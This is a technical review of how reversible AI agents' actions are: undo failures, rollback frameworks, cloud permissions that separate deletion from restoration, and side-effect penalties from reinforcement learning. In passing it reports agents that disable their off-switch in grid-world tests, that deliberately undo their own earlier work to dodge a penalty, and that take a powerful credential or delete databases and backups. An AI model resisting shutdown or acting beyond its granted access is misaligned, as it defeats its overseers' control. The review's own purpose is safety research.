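The evidence on quality is weaker. When Zhai and colleagues varied the share of tools that were easy to reverse, the rule did better than carrying on at only one of four settings. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, compared with 2.08 for ignoring the user and 2.48 for restarting.

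They also prove that the earliest conflict is the best place to roll back to, assuming that exactly reversible steps never cause a conflict and that going further back always costs more. But the proof compares only different points to return to. Suppose the agent booked the indoor room and then hired a speaker who would suit a barbecue just as well. Under the rule, the agent cancels both, although cancelling only the room would be cheaper. The proof doesn't cover that option. The main experiment could not have exposed this weakness, because the agent never got as far as hiring the speaker.

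The paper's broader conclusion does not depend on the rule. Once an agent has taken an action that conflicts with what its user wants, only different tools or a different order of work can remove the burden of reversing it, not a better planner or a more capable model. This follows more from the paper's definitions than from its experiments, but it is a good reason to leave payments and announcements until last.

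They calculate the share of a task's tools that are harmless or exactly reversible, and infer from it how many actions in a run will be neither. This goes too far, because the inference works only if the agent uses all its tools equally often.

### When the undo command does the wrong thing

An action's class reflects someone's belief about whether the earlier state can be recovered. Waghmare and Sufi tested several such beliefs by performing an action, running the standard undo and comparing the states before and after. They ran some tests in Git, which most programmers use to record versions of their files as a series of commits, and others in SQLite, a small database.

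| The agent's action | The undo | If nothing else was going on | If something else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Put back the saved copy | Restores the file | Erases a colleague's later edit |
| Makes a Git commit | Soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit | Restores the earlier state | Loses the markers of an unfinished merge |
| Makes a Git commit | The same soft reset | Restores the earlier state | Takes a colleague's newer commit off the branch and leaves the agent's |
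| Creates a database table | Drop the table | Restores the earlier contents | Erases a row that someone has added since |

The file test covered four versions of a text file. Restoring the saved copy worked on all four when there were no later edits, but when a colleague had since changed a different paragraph, it erased the colleague's work on all four. An undo that went ahead only if the file was unchanged since the agent's edit stopped and left the colleague's work alone. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge also stopped and left the file as it was.

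The planning definition cannot distinguish good from bad outcomes here, because it assumes that nobody else acts in the meantime. After the colleague's edit, *b*, the file is in state *b*[*a*[*s*]]. Restoring the saved copy gives *s*, which is a perfect reversal under this definition. But the colleague wants *b*[*s*], the file as it would be if the agent had never touched it.

Sometimes an agent's action can't be undone without losing someone else's later work. If the agent creates a table and someone adds a row to it, that row would have had no table to go in without the agent. In both of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, dropping the table returned the database to exactly its original contents but destroyed the new row. Someone has to decide whether the row is worth keeping the table for, which an undo command can't do.

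Even within an undo window, the longer a reversal is delayed, the more likely it is to destroy work done since the action. PocketOS faced a version of this problem when it restarted from an old copy on the Saturday. Anything its customers entered that day would have been missing from the data that Railway recovered on the Sunday.

In the unfinished merge, the undo failed even though no second person was involved. When a programmer is combining two lines of work, Git keeps markers so that the next commit will join them. The agent's commit removed those markers. The soft reset restored the branch and the files but not the markers, so the next commit would record only one of the two histories. Waghmare and Sufi's own catalogue had listed a Git commit as R1 on the grounds that a soft reset undoes it.

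In another test, the undo command was `ROLLBACK`, which abandons changes in SQL, the standard database language. It did nothing because the tool made its changes permanent before returning a result. Saving the old values first and writing them back did work, with a check that stopped the reversal if someone had since changed the same row.

Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a plain text box, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox brought the unsaved draft back, but Safari returned an empty box. All three lost drafts typed in a rich text editor. When the page itself saved every keystroke locally, the draft came back in all three. The browsers were not set up identically, so differences in setup may have affected the results. Still, closing a tab can't be classed as simply reversible or irreversible, because recovery depends partly on how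 the page's developer wrote it.

Waghmare and Sufi tested most of these scenarios with only two cases, chosen to probe particular claims, so the results can't be used to estimate how often undo fails in practice. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a soft reset always undoes a commit. An undo command makes an action reversible only if it works in the system's current state, for the principal who would run it, without destroying what others have done since.

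### How agent systems carry out undo

Developers have been building undo into agent software for several years. *GoEX* (2024) proposed that people check the results of an agent's actions afterwards instead of supervising each step, which is reasonable only if they can reverse the actions they don't like. It also noted that undo often depends on how much access the system has, and that limited access may make it impossible in Gmail.

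*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of cooperating agents. Its system pairs every operation with a compensating one and saves, with each step, what recovery would need, such as confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines. It keeps this information outside the language model, which may lose track of earlier steps in a long task. It also records which steps depend on which others, so that after a failure it can work out what needs compensating. With this record of dependencies, an agent that cancels the indoor room could in principle keep the speaker.

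Chang and Geng describe a compensated workflow as returning to its original state. Yet in their travel example, compensating for a flight means cancelling it "with applicable fees", so the traveller does not get all the money back. The cancellation is R2 at best on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, and only if someone knows the fee in advance.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether compensation works, because they gave language models scheduling puzzles about a family dinner and a wedding, in March 2025, and none involved cancelling a real booking. The failures are still relevant to undoing actions. In the wedding puzzle, a driver called Pat reaches the airport at 12:40, and news of a traffic jam arrives at 1:00. DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which Pat sets off for the airport after 1:00, as if the completed journey had never happened. Models have improved greatly since then,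 but a log of completed actions is easy to keep and does not depend on the model's memory.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of agents to repair failures in cloud services. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it, and an undo agent reverts fixes that don't work. As *POLAR* describes the process, the system groups its repair actions into limited batches and saves a checkpoint for each. The undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken so it can reverse the most recent first. The system then keeps or reverts each batch based on a score for the severity of the problem.

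Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. Undo may therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, because an agent that can reverse a bad repair can try another. But cloud repair is well suited to undo, since much of the work is changing settings that the same system can change back. An undo agent could do less for a team that sends emails.

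### Why restoring the agent does not reverse its actions

Many agent products let a user rewind the agent to an earlier checkpoint and try again, but this often doesn't reverse the agent's actions. Zhai and colleagues explain why by splitting the state into the agent's context, meaning everything it has read, written and concluded so far, and the world outside. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but restoring the outside world requires reversing each action.

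Some systems restore files as well. *L3M* (2026) describes agent software that saves the old contents of a file before each write so it can put them back. It has a separate category for cases where the software can restore the agent's own state but the effect may already have reached the outside world.

Restoring only the agent can be worse than restoring nothing, because the agent loses its record of what it did. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500, then crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The agent's restored context doesn't include the transfer, so the agent sends the money again.

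Banks and other services have a standard defence against repeated requests: each request carries a unique reference, and the service ignores a second request with the same one. Ordinary software reuses the reference when it retries, but a language model writes the request afresh and may invent a new reference, so a repeated payment can look like a separate transaction. In an experiment with simulated services, Zheng and colleagues found a duplicate action in all 10 runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of 10 runs that didn't. The contrast points to the restore as the cause, though ten runs with one model can't establish how often this happens to agents in general. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an action would happen only once.

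One proposed way to stop an agent restored from a checkpoint from repeating irreversible actions is to log those actions outside the checkpoint. When the agent tries to repeat one, the software would return the recorded result without running the action again. This remedy had not yet been built and tested when it was proposed.

An agent can lose track of its actions even without a rewind. A service may carry out a request and then lose its connection before confirming it. The agent sees an error and does not know whether the action happened. Undoing the action is then as risky as retrying it, since refunding a charge that never went through creates a new mistake.

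*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with this. Two small open models completed 83.54% of office and cloud tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.72% of the cases they could otherwise complete. With the simplest strategy, retrying after any error, they duplicated an action in 53.33% of trials. Both models were far weaker than the best available in 2026, but newer commercial models showed the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

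On three tasks, Sah and colleagues gave each request a fixed reference, and the service checked for repeats. The agents recovered every time and duplicated nothing. On five other tasks, the service had no such check, and retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials, with or without the reference. An agent's developer can attach a reference to every request, but only the company that runs the service can add the check for repeats.

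## How do databases and cloud systems divide the right to destroy from the right to restore?

The company that runs a service decides which permissions its customers can grant, and therefore whether they can give an agent the right to delete something without the right to restore it. Database and cloud engineers have made such decisions for decades, mostly with careless or hostile staff in mind.

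### Before and after commit

A program can roll back a database transaction until it commits the changes, which makes them permanent. Until then, the reversal rule holds by default, so a program allowed to delete rows from a bookings table needs no further permission to undo the deletion.

Once a deletion is committed, putting the rows back is a new action with its own permissions. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has separate rights to read, insert, update and delete rows in each table. An agent with only the right to delete cannot save the rows beforehand or insert them again afterwards. It can only delete every row in the table, because selecting rows by a condition such as "older than a year" requires the right to read.

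If nobody saved the deleted rows, recovery depends on backups and the database's log of changes, which the server's administrators control. In point-in-time recovery, an administrator restores an older full copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as a minute before the deletion. This returns the whole database to that moment, so the administrator may prefer to restore into a separate copy and transfer only the lost rows.

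Agents often make changes irreversible without choosing to, because many database tools commit each command automatically unless the user opens a transaction first. In MySQL, dropping a table commits immediately even inside a transaction, whereas PostgreSQL can roll the drop back.

Long transactions hold up other users, so a cloud provider that wants to give customers a month to change their minds has to let them undo a deletion after it happens.

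### A waiting period for encryption keys

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) holds encryption keys for data stored elsewhere. Once a key is deleted, in most cases nobody can decrypt the data or backups encrypted under it. An agent with no access to a database could therefore destroy it by deleting one key. AWS warns that KMS does not record how much data depends on each key.

KMS has no command that deletes a key immediately. Deletion goes in four steps:

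1. A principal with the permission `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` requests the deletion and sets a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The default is 30.
2. The key becomes "pending deletion", and nobody can use it to encrypt or decrypt.
3. Until the period ends, a principal with `kms:CancelKeyDeletion` can call the deletion off. The key comes back disabled, so someone with `kms:EnableKey` has to switch it on again.
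4. When the period ends, KMS deletes the key for good.

The waiting period prevents permanent loss but not an outage, which can start at step 2. AWS lets customers set an alarm for any attempt to use a key pending deletion, which reveals who still needs it. The alarm can miss some users, though. Some KMS keys are pairs, with a public key that encrypts and a private key that decrypts. Anyone who has downloaded the public key can keep encrypting messages outside KMS without causing an error or triggering the alarm, and nobody will be able to read those messages once the private key is deleted.

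AWS advises customers who are unsure about deleting an encryption key to disable it instead. Like scheduling deletion, disabling a key stops people from using it, so customers can find out who still needs it, but there is no deadline after which the data is lost. An agent that cleans up unused keys could have permission to disable them and leave deletion to someone else.

According to AWS's *Control access to key deletion*, normally only key administrators can schedule or cancel a deletion, and the sample policy gives administrators both permissions. A company can also split the permissions, for example by letting an engineer on night duty cancel deletions but not schedule them. The worst the engineer could do with that permission is keep a key that the company wanted gone. The company can also restrict the waiting periods that a principal may choose, so that an agent allowed to schedule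 deletions must always allow the full 30 days.

The sample policy shows that permission names can mislead. It includes `kms:Delete*`, which covers every KMS permission whose name starts with "Delete", but it must list `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` separately because that name starts with "Schedule". The wildcard does cover `kms:DeleteImportedKeyMaterial`, which deletes key material that customers supplied themselves. Anyone who still has the original material and is permitted to import it again can reverse that deletion. An auditor who searched for names starting with "Delete" would therefore find this reversible action but miss the irreversible one, `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion`.

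The policy also includes `kms:Put*`, which lets administrators rewrite the key's policy. An administrator without the right to delete the key could rewrite the policy to grant themselves that right.

### Delete, recover and purge

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, separates deletion from destruction more explicitly. Its Key Vault service stores keys, certificates and secrets such as passwords in containers called vaults. Deleting a vault or an item in it is a soft delete. According to Microsoft, what was deleted stays recoverable for 90 days by default, and the customer can choose a period from 7 to 90 days only when creating the vault. During that period, recovering it requires one permission and purging it, which destroys it at once, requires another. Tenable's *8.3.5 Ensure 'Purge protection' is set to 'Enabled'*, a security checklist item, notes that Microsoft turned soft delete on for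 all vaults in February 2025 and that customers can no longer opt out.

Microsoft separates deleting from purging to guard against a rogue employee. If that employee can delete but only a different, trusted role can purge, immediate data loss "effectively requires quorum", meaning that more than one person has to take part.

In Azure Key Vault, the roles a company assigns determine whether the same user can both delete and purge. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Security* defines a Key Vault Contributor, who can manage vaults but not purge deleted ones. A Key Vault Crypto Officer can perform any action on the keys inside a vault except managing permissions. That includes deleting and purging, so unless the vault has further protection, one officer can destroy a key in two requests.

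Roles with similar names can also carry different powers. The "contributor" role in Managed HSM, Azure's hardware-based alternative to vaults, includes the right to purge, unlike the Key Vault contributor role. Microsoft's *Local RBAC built-in roles for Managed HSM* describes an officer who can recover or purge deleted keys but has almost no other rights over keys, so someone else has to delete a key first. But this officer also manages roles, and could presumably take on one that allows deletion.

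When someone deletes an Azure key vault, Azure also deletes the role assignments attached to it, which determine who may use it. Recovering the vault does not restore them. A Key Vault Contributor can delete and recover a vault but cannot assign roles, so an agent with this role cannot fully reverse its own deletion. If it deletes the wrong vault and recovers it a minute later, the keys and passwords come back, but applications that relied on the lost assignments stay locked out until someone who can assign roles recreates them.

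An optional setting called purge protection prevents anyone from purging a vault or its contents before the retention period ends. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* states that nobody, including Microsoft, can override the setting or turn it off, so turning it on is also irreversible. The usual drawback is small. Nobody can reuse a deleted vault's name until the period ends. But an agent that deletes and rebuilds a test vault under the same name every night would get stuck after the first deletion, for up to 90 days.

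The same Microsoft guide includes sample commands for letting a user restore deleted items, and each grants both `recover` and `purge`. A developer who copied one so that an agent could restore items it deleted by mistake would also let the agent delete them permanently.

### Undeleting a file by deleting something else

In Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, the same permission can grant both the right to undo and the right to destroy. If a bucket, S3's container for files, has versioning turned on, S3 keeps the old versions of each file when someone replaces or deletes it.

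Suppose an agent deletes `prices.csv` from an S3 bucket with versioning enabled. An ordinary delete request, which doesn't name a version, requires `s3:DeleteObject`. S3 keeps all the existing versions and adds a delete marker, so ordinary requests for the file return an error. To delete a version permanently, the agent has to name it in the request and hold a different permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`.

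AWS's *Managing delete markers* explains that restoring a deleted S3 file means deleting its delete marker. S3 treats the marker as a version, so the request has to specify that version, and AWS's *How can I retrieve an Amazon S3 object that was deleted* confirms that this requires the `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` permission. In the web console, the user has to type "permanently delete" to get the file back. An agent with this permission can undo its mistaken deletions, but it can also destroy every version of every file the permission covers.

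A safer way is to copy an old version into the same bucket, where it becomes the newest version. AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations* lists `s3:GetObjectVersion` for reading the old version and `s3:PutObject` for writing the copy. An agent that doesn't know the version's identifier also needs `s3:ListBucketVersions` to look it up. Nothing is lost, though the delete marker stays in the file's history, so the restoration isn't exact. But `s3:GetObjectVersion` also lets the agent read versions that someone replaced for a good reason, such as a file that once contained a password.

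The same choice arises when someone replaces a good file with a bad one. AWS's *Restoring previous versions* describes both copying the good version so that it becomes the current one and permanently deleting the bad one, but the web console offers only deletion. The guide's Python example deletes every version newer than the one the user wants back, so the rollback also permanently destroys any correction a colleague has uploaded since.

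AWS's separate backup service restricts restores more tightly. According to AWS, restoring to the original bucket never overwrites an existing file or deletes files added since the backup. This kind of restore therefore cannot repair a file that someone has overwritten with bad data, because a file of that name still exists.

Repeating an ordinary delete in S3 makes it harder to undo. If an agent gets no confirmation and sends the request again, S3 adds a second delete marker, and the file stays hidden until someone removes both.

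The effect of `s3:DeleteObject` also depends on the bucket's settings. Without versioning, an ordinary delete is final. AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* explains that if a customer turns versioning on and later suspends it, an ordinary delete removes only a version whose identifier is "null", which S3 assigns to files written before versioning began or while it is suspended. Anyone who can change the versioning setting can therefore change what other principals' delete requests do. A principal with `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` can also set a rule that discards old versions after some number of days, even without either delete permission.

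### When the protection is the one-way door

S3 Object Lock stops people from permanently deleting a version until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes.

In governance mode, a principal with `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` can still delete the version or shorten its protection, but the request must include a header asking to bypass the lock. The web console adds this header automatically, so a privileged user can delete a protected version there by mistake, while the same deletion would fail in a script that omits the header. At Railway, the dashboard was the safer route until the end of April 2026, because only deletions made there gave customers a 48-hour window.

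In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version before its retention period ends, not even the account's root user, who normally has every permission. Nobody can change the mode or shorten the period either. The only way to delete the version sooner is to delete the whole AWS account.

The permission to set a retention period, `s3:PutObjectRetention`, is the same for both modes. Suppose a company asks an agent to protect 100 terabytes of backups for ten days, and the agent sets ten years in compliance mode. At $20 per terabyte per month, the company is now committed to $240,000 of storage. If the backups contain personal data that the law requires the company to erase, it may not be able to comply, whatever it spends. AWS lets customers cap the retention period and suggests testing settings in governance mode first.

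Both the reversal rule and the policy of allowing only reversible actions would forbid an agent from setting a compliance lock. Yet such a lock is one of the best defences against an agent that deletes a live database together with its backups. The company can avoid this conflict by giving the bucket a default retention period, which S3 applies to every new file. An agent that writes backups then needs no permission to lock them. But each upload becomes an action the agent cannot undo, because nobody can delete the new version until its retention period ends.

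Object Lock also offers a legal hold, which has no end date. An agent with the `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` permission can both place and remove a hold. This satisfies the reversal rule, but it also means that a hold does not protect a file from that agent.

Another option, which AWS calls variable retention, works more like the waiting period in KMS. With a duration of 30 days, the earliest date on which anyone may delete the file stays 30 days away until someone releases the hold. The date then becomes fixed, and the company has 30 days to notice before the file can be deleted. AWS suggests using this option against ransomware and accidental deletion.

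None of these locks guarantees that a file stays usable. An ordinary delete still adds a marker that hides the locked file. If the file was encrypted under a KMS key that someone has since deleted, the company must keep storing data that nobody can read.

### Locking out the author

An agent that edits an access policy can lock itself out, just as it can by removing its own administrator rights. An S3 bucket's policy lists who may do what with it. Suppose an agent running in the cloud changes this policy to deny every request from outside the company's office network. The agent's next request then fails, as does its attempt to correct the policy, because in AWS an explicit denial overrides any permission. The root user of the account that owns the bucket can still remove the policy, so the company can undo a change that the agent cannot.

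KMS has no such exception for root users, who have only the access that a key's policy gives them. By default, however, KMS rejects a new key policy that would prevent the caller from changing it again. This is close to the reversal rule, applied to a single action in a working service, but it does not guarantee a reversal. A policy that locks out every application passes the check as long as its author can still edit it, and the author can restore the old policy only if someone kept the text. A caller can also switch the check off, and if the new policy then locks everyone out, the company has to ask AWS for help.

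An Azure administrator can place a resource lock on a vault, a database or another resource so that nobody can delete it, whatever their role, until someone removes the lock. Normally, only owners and those who manage access can remove it. An agent with the Key Vault Contributor role, for instance, can delete an unlocked vault but cannot remove a lock, because the role can only read Azure's authorisation settings. An agent running as an owner can remove the lock and then delete the vault, which takes only one extra request. The lock covers only the resource itself, so an agent with rights over a vault's contents can still delete the keys inside a locked vault.

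| Action | Permission to cause it | Permission to reverse it | Undo window | Who usually holds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete database rows, before commit | Delete rights on the table | None needed beyond the open transaction | Until commit | The same program holds both |
| Delete database rows, after commit | Delete rights on the table | Access to backups and logs, or a saved copy and insert rights | As long as a copy exists | An application; a database administrator |
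| Schedule deletion of a KMS key | `kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion` | `kms:CancelKeyDeletion`, then `kms:EnableKey` | 7–30 days | Key administrators hold all three |
| Delete an Azure key vault | Rights to manage vaults | The same, plus the right to reassign roles | 7–90 days, unless someone purges it | Key Vault Contributor; an access administrator for the roles |
| Purge a deleted vault | `Microsoft.KeyVault/locations/deletedVaults/purge/action` | None exists | None | Subscription owner or Key Vault Purge Operator; nobody |
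| Delete an S3 file, with versioning on | `s3:DeleteObject` | `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, or `s3:GetObjectVersion` with `s3:PutObject` | As long as old versions remain | Applications; storage administrators |
| Destroy an S3 version | `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` | None exists | None | Storage administrators; nobody |
| Lock a version in governance mode | `s3:PutObjectRetention` | `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` | Until the lock expires | Backup software or administrators; a few trusted users |
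| Lock a version in compliance mode | `s3:PutObjectRetention` | None, short of deleting the account | None | Backup software or administrators; nobody |
| Change a bucket's policy | `s3:PutBucketPolicy` | `s3:PutBucketPolicy` or `s3:DeleteBucketPolicy`, if the new policy still allows it | No limit | Storage administrators; the root user after a lock-out |

### What happens if nobody notices

KMS, Key Vault and versioned S3 buckets all separate deletion from final destruction, but they differ in what happens if nobody acts. A deleted KMS key or Azure vault is permanently destroyed when its waiting period ends, so Microsoft's "quorum" applies only to early destruction. If one person deletes a vault on 1 March with the default 90-day period, it will be gone by 30 May unless someone else recovers it. In S3, old versions stay until someone deletes them or sets a rule that does. A company that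 reviewed its agent's deletions only twice a year could therefore lose a vault but would still have its S3 files, though it would pay more for storage.

The undo rights differ just as much in the harm they can do. Cancelling a key's deletion, recovering a vault and copying an old version of a file forward all destroy nothing. Removing a delete marker is also harmless in itself, but it requires `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, which also allows an agent to permanently delete every version of the file. To let an agent restore things but not destroy them, a company can grant `recover` without `purge` in Azure, and the right to copy old versions without `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` in S3. It has to set this up deliberately, because Microsoft's sample commands grant both Azure rights and the S3 console undeletes files only by removing the delete marker.

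## How has research on side effects measured irreversibility?

Permissions determine who can restore an earlier state, but they don't measure how bad it would be to lose that state. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to measure this. In this branch of AI, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its designer decides what earns reward. Designers leave out things that matter. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will walk into a vase on the shortest path.

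Nobody can list every vase in advance, so impact regularization adds a general penalty for changing the world more than the task needs:

total reward = *r* − *β* · *d*(current state; baseline state)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, and the baseline is the state that the designer chooses for comparison. The measure *d* is the distance between the current state and the baseline, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use the example of an omelette to explain how large the weight should be. The penalty should outweigh the benefit of the time a robot saves by breaking the vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Unlike the reversal rule, impact regularization allows an agent to do something irreversible if the reward for the task outweighs the penalty.

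### The price of locking an account

Krakovna and colleagues build their measure on reachability, which says how easily an agent in state *x* can get to state *s*:

*R*(*x*; *s*) = the highest expected value of *γ*ᴺ that any policy achieves

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *s*, and *γ* is a discount factor. If *γ* is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state two steps away has 0.81. If the agent can never get to *s*, the reachability is 0. This *R* is a number, unlike the *R*(*p*, *a*, *s*) of the reversal rule, which is either true or false.

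The simplest penalty would be 1 − *R*(current; baseline), which is highest when the agent cannot get back. But it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at everything the agent could have reached. Their relative reachability penalty is:

*d* = the average, over all states *s*, of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

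Taking the maximum with 0 ensures that only losses count. For example, a world has one customer account, which is either active or locked, and a support agent locks it. The baseline is doing nothing, which leaves the account active.

| State to reach | From the baseline (active) | After locking, if the agent cannot unlock | After locking, if the agent can unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
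| Locked | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The second row adds nothing to the penalty, because locking the account makes the locked state easier to reach. The first row gives:

Cannot unlock: (1 − 0) / 2 = 0.5

Can unlock: (1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.05

The penalty for the same act is ten times as large because the agent lacks one permission. That seems wrong if an administrator can unlock the account at once, since the customer is locked out no longer than if the agent could unlock it itself.

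The formula can account for the administrator, because *N* counts the steps until the account is active again, whoever unlocks it. If the designer's model of the world includes an administrator who responds to a ticket within one step, the penalty falls to 0.05. If the response takes ten steps, the penalty is (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 2, or about 0.33. The tenfold difference appears only when the model leaves the administrator out. The penalty then reflects only what the agent itself is authorized to undo, so it overstates the harm wherever someone else can fix the problem quickly.

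The lower figure can also be misleading, because reachability is calculated as if the agent will follow the best possible policy for returning to the earlier state. An agent that has misread a fraud alert believes the lock is correct and has no reason to remove it. Permission to unlock still cuts the penalty to 0.05, even if the agent never notices its mistake.

Relative reachability can also be insensitive to the size of a loss. Suppose an agent can delete any of 100 independent files and restore none of them, and *γ* is 1, so that only permanent losses count. Deleting one file puts half of all possible combinations of files out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The second deletion adds 0.25 and the third 0.125. Deleting all 100 brings the total to just under 1, so the first deletion adds about as much as the other 99 together. The penalty therefore gives an agent less reason to avoid further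 deletions after the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this but would require someone to choose the weights.

### Choosing what to compare with

The starting state and the result of doing nothing are the same in the account example, but they differ when other people also act. The choice of baseline then changes what the agent learns to do.

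Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent crossing a sushi restaurant while a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who will eat it. The agent's task doesn't involve the dish. But eating is irreversible, so a penalty measured against the world's starting state gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this interference.

Measuring side effects against what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but creates another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase departs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore earns the most by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

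The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action is therefore penalized once, and breaking the vase later doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. This comparison can miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact one step later. The remedy is to simulate what follows with and without the action, with the agent doing nothing more in either case.

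| Baseline | What the agent may learn to do | The same fault in a support agent |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Prevent changes that other people make | Stops an administrator from closing old accounts |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Undo its own task after the reward | Locks a fraudster's account, then unlocks it |
| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leave its own mess, because tidying up earns nothing | Turns off an alert for maintenance and leaves it off |

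In the second row, an agent without permission to unlock accounts could not undo its work. Here the asymmetric permission is a protection.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines by training a simple agent for 10,000 episodes in small grid worlds and averaging the results over 20 runs. Relative reachability made the agent remove the sushi when the baseline was the starting state. It made the agent return the vase to the belt with the inaction baseline and a discount factor of 0.99. The agent did neither with the stepwise baseline. These worlds were built to expose particular faults, so the results show that a fault can occur but give little evidence of how often it would. The researchers also tried eight values of *β* for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. A designer who could score those preferences outside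 a test world would need a penalty less.

The stepwise baseline also has critics. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for that future damage when it opens the door, but it gets no offsetting reward for closing the door, even though the owner wants it closed. The example comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which proposed letting the agent offset any of its effects and continuing to reward it while its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that rewarding the agent this way gives it a reason to avoid being shut down.

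Researchers also point out that doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash, and almost any other damage looks acceptable compared with that baseline. An agent halfway through moving a company's database may face the same problem, because stopping there could be the worst option.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, including states that nobody would want. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method based on goals instead. The method, AUP, penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't trying to achieve.

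Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the total discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = the sum over *i* of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

*r*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

The weight *λ* has the same role as *β*. Dividing by Scale(*s*), the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

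In the support agent example, one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the account is active, and another gives 1 for every step it is locked. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10. If the agent does nothing, it could still collect 10 under the first goal and 9 under the second, because locking the account takes one step.

| After locking | Active goal | Locked goal | Penalty | Penalty / Scale |
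|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot unlock | 0 | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 11 / 19 ≈ 0.58 |
| The agent can unlock | 9 | 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 / 19 ≈ 0.11 |

The missing permission still makes the lock more than five times as expensive. AUP, too, measures what the agent can do next.

The 1 that appears in both sums is a gain, since locking the account helps the agent keep it locked. Relative reachability ignores gains, but Turner and colleagues penalize them because of how an agent might respond to shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, it can keep its ability to pursue every goal by disabling the switch. A penalty that counts only losses would be zero for this action, while one that also counts gains would be large.

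Turner and colleagues tested this in five grid worlds. The agent passed all five with the full version of AUP, but with the original form of relative reachability it disabled the off-switch and put the rescued vase back. They expected relative reachability to pass as well if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The tests therefore support those two choices more than they support measuring goals instead of states. Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses but not when it counted every change. They warn that penalizing gains can discourage an agent from making improvements people want.

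A version of AUP that learned without a model of the world failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch immediately with waiting one step and then disabling it, which gave a difference of only 1. Comparing with shutdown would have given a difference of 250 at the discount factor used in the tests, 0.996. The same problem could arise when an agent finds a powerful credential, as the PocketOS agent did. Taking the credential now is barely different from taking it one step later, so a penalty based on that comparison would be very small.

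Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals were random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough to discourage side effects. Their explanation is that breaking something interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer meant to specify. But in a grid of a few squares, it takes only a few random goals to involve every object. Lindner and colleagues doubt that a measure of impact can leave out value judgments in richer settings. They imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No setting of *λ* solves this, because a low value permits the toxic waste and a high value shuts the plant down.

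The weight is hard to set even without such conflicts. Designers often start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues note that the range of good values may be so narrow that a single reduction skips past it, and the agent goes from doing nothing to causing damage.

### Learning what can be undone

All of these calculations need to know where each action leads. Other researchers have had agents learn that from experience.

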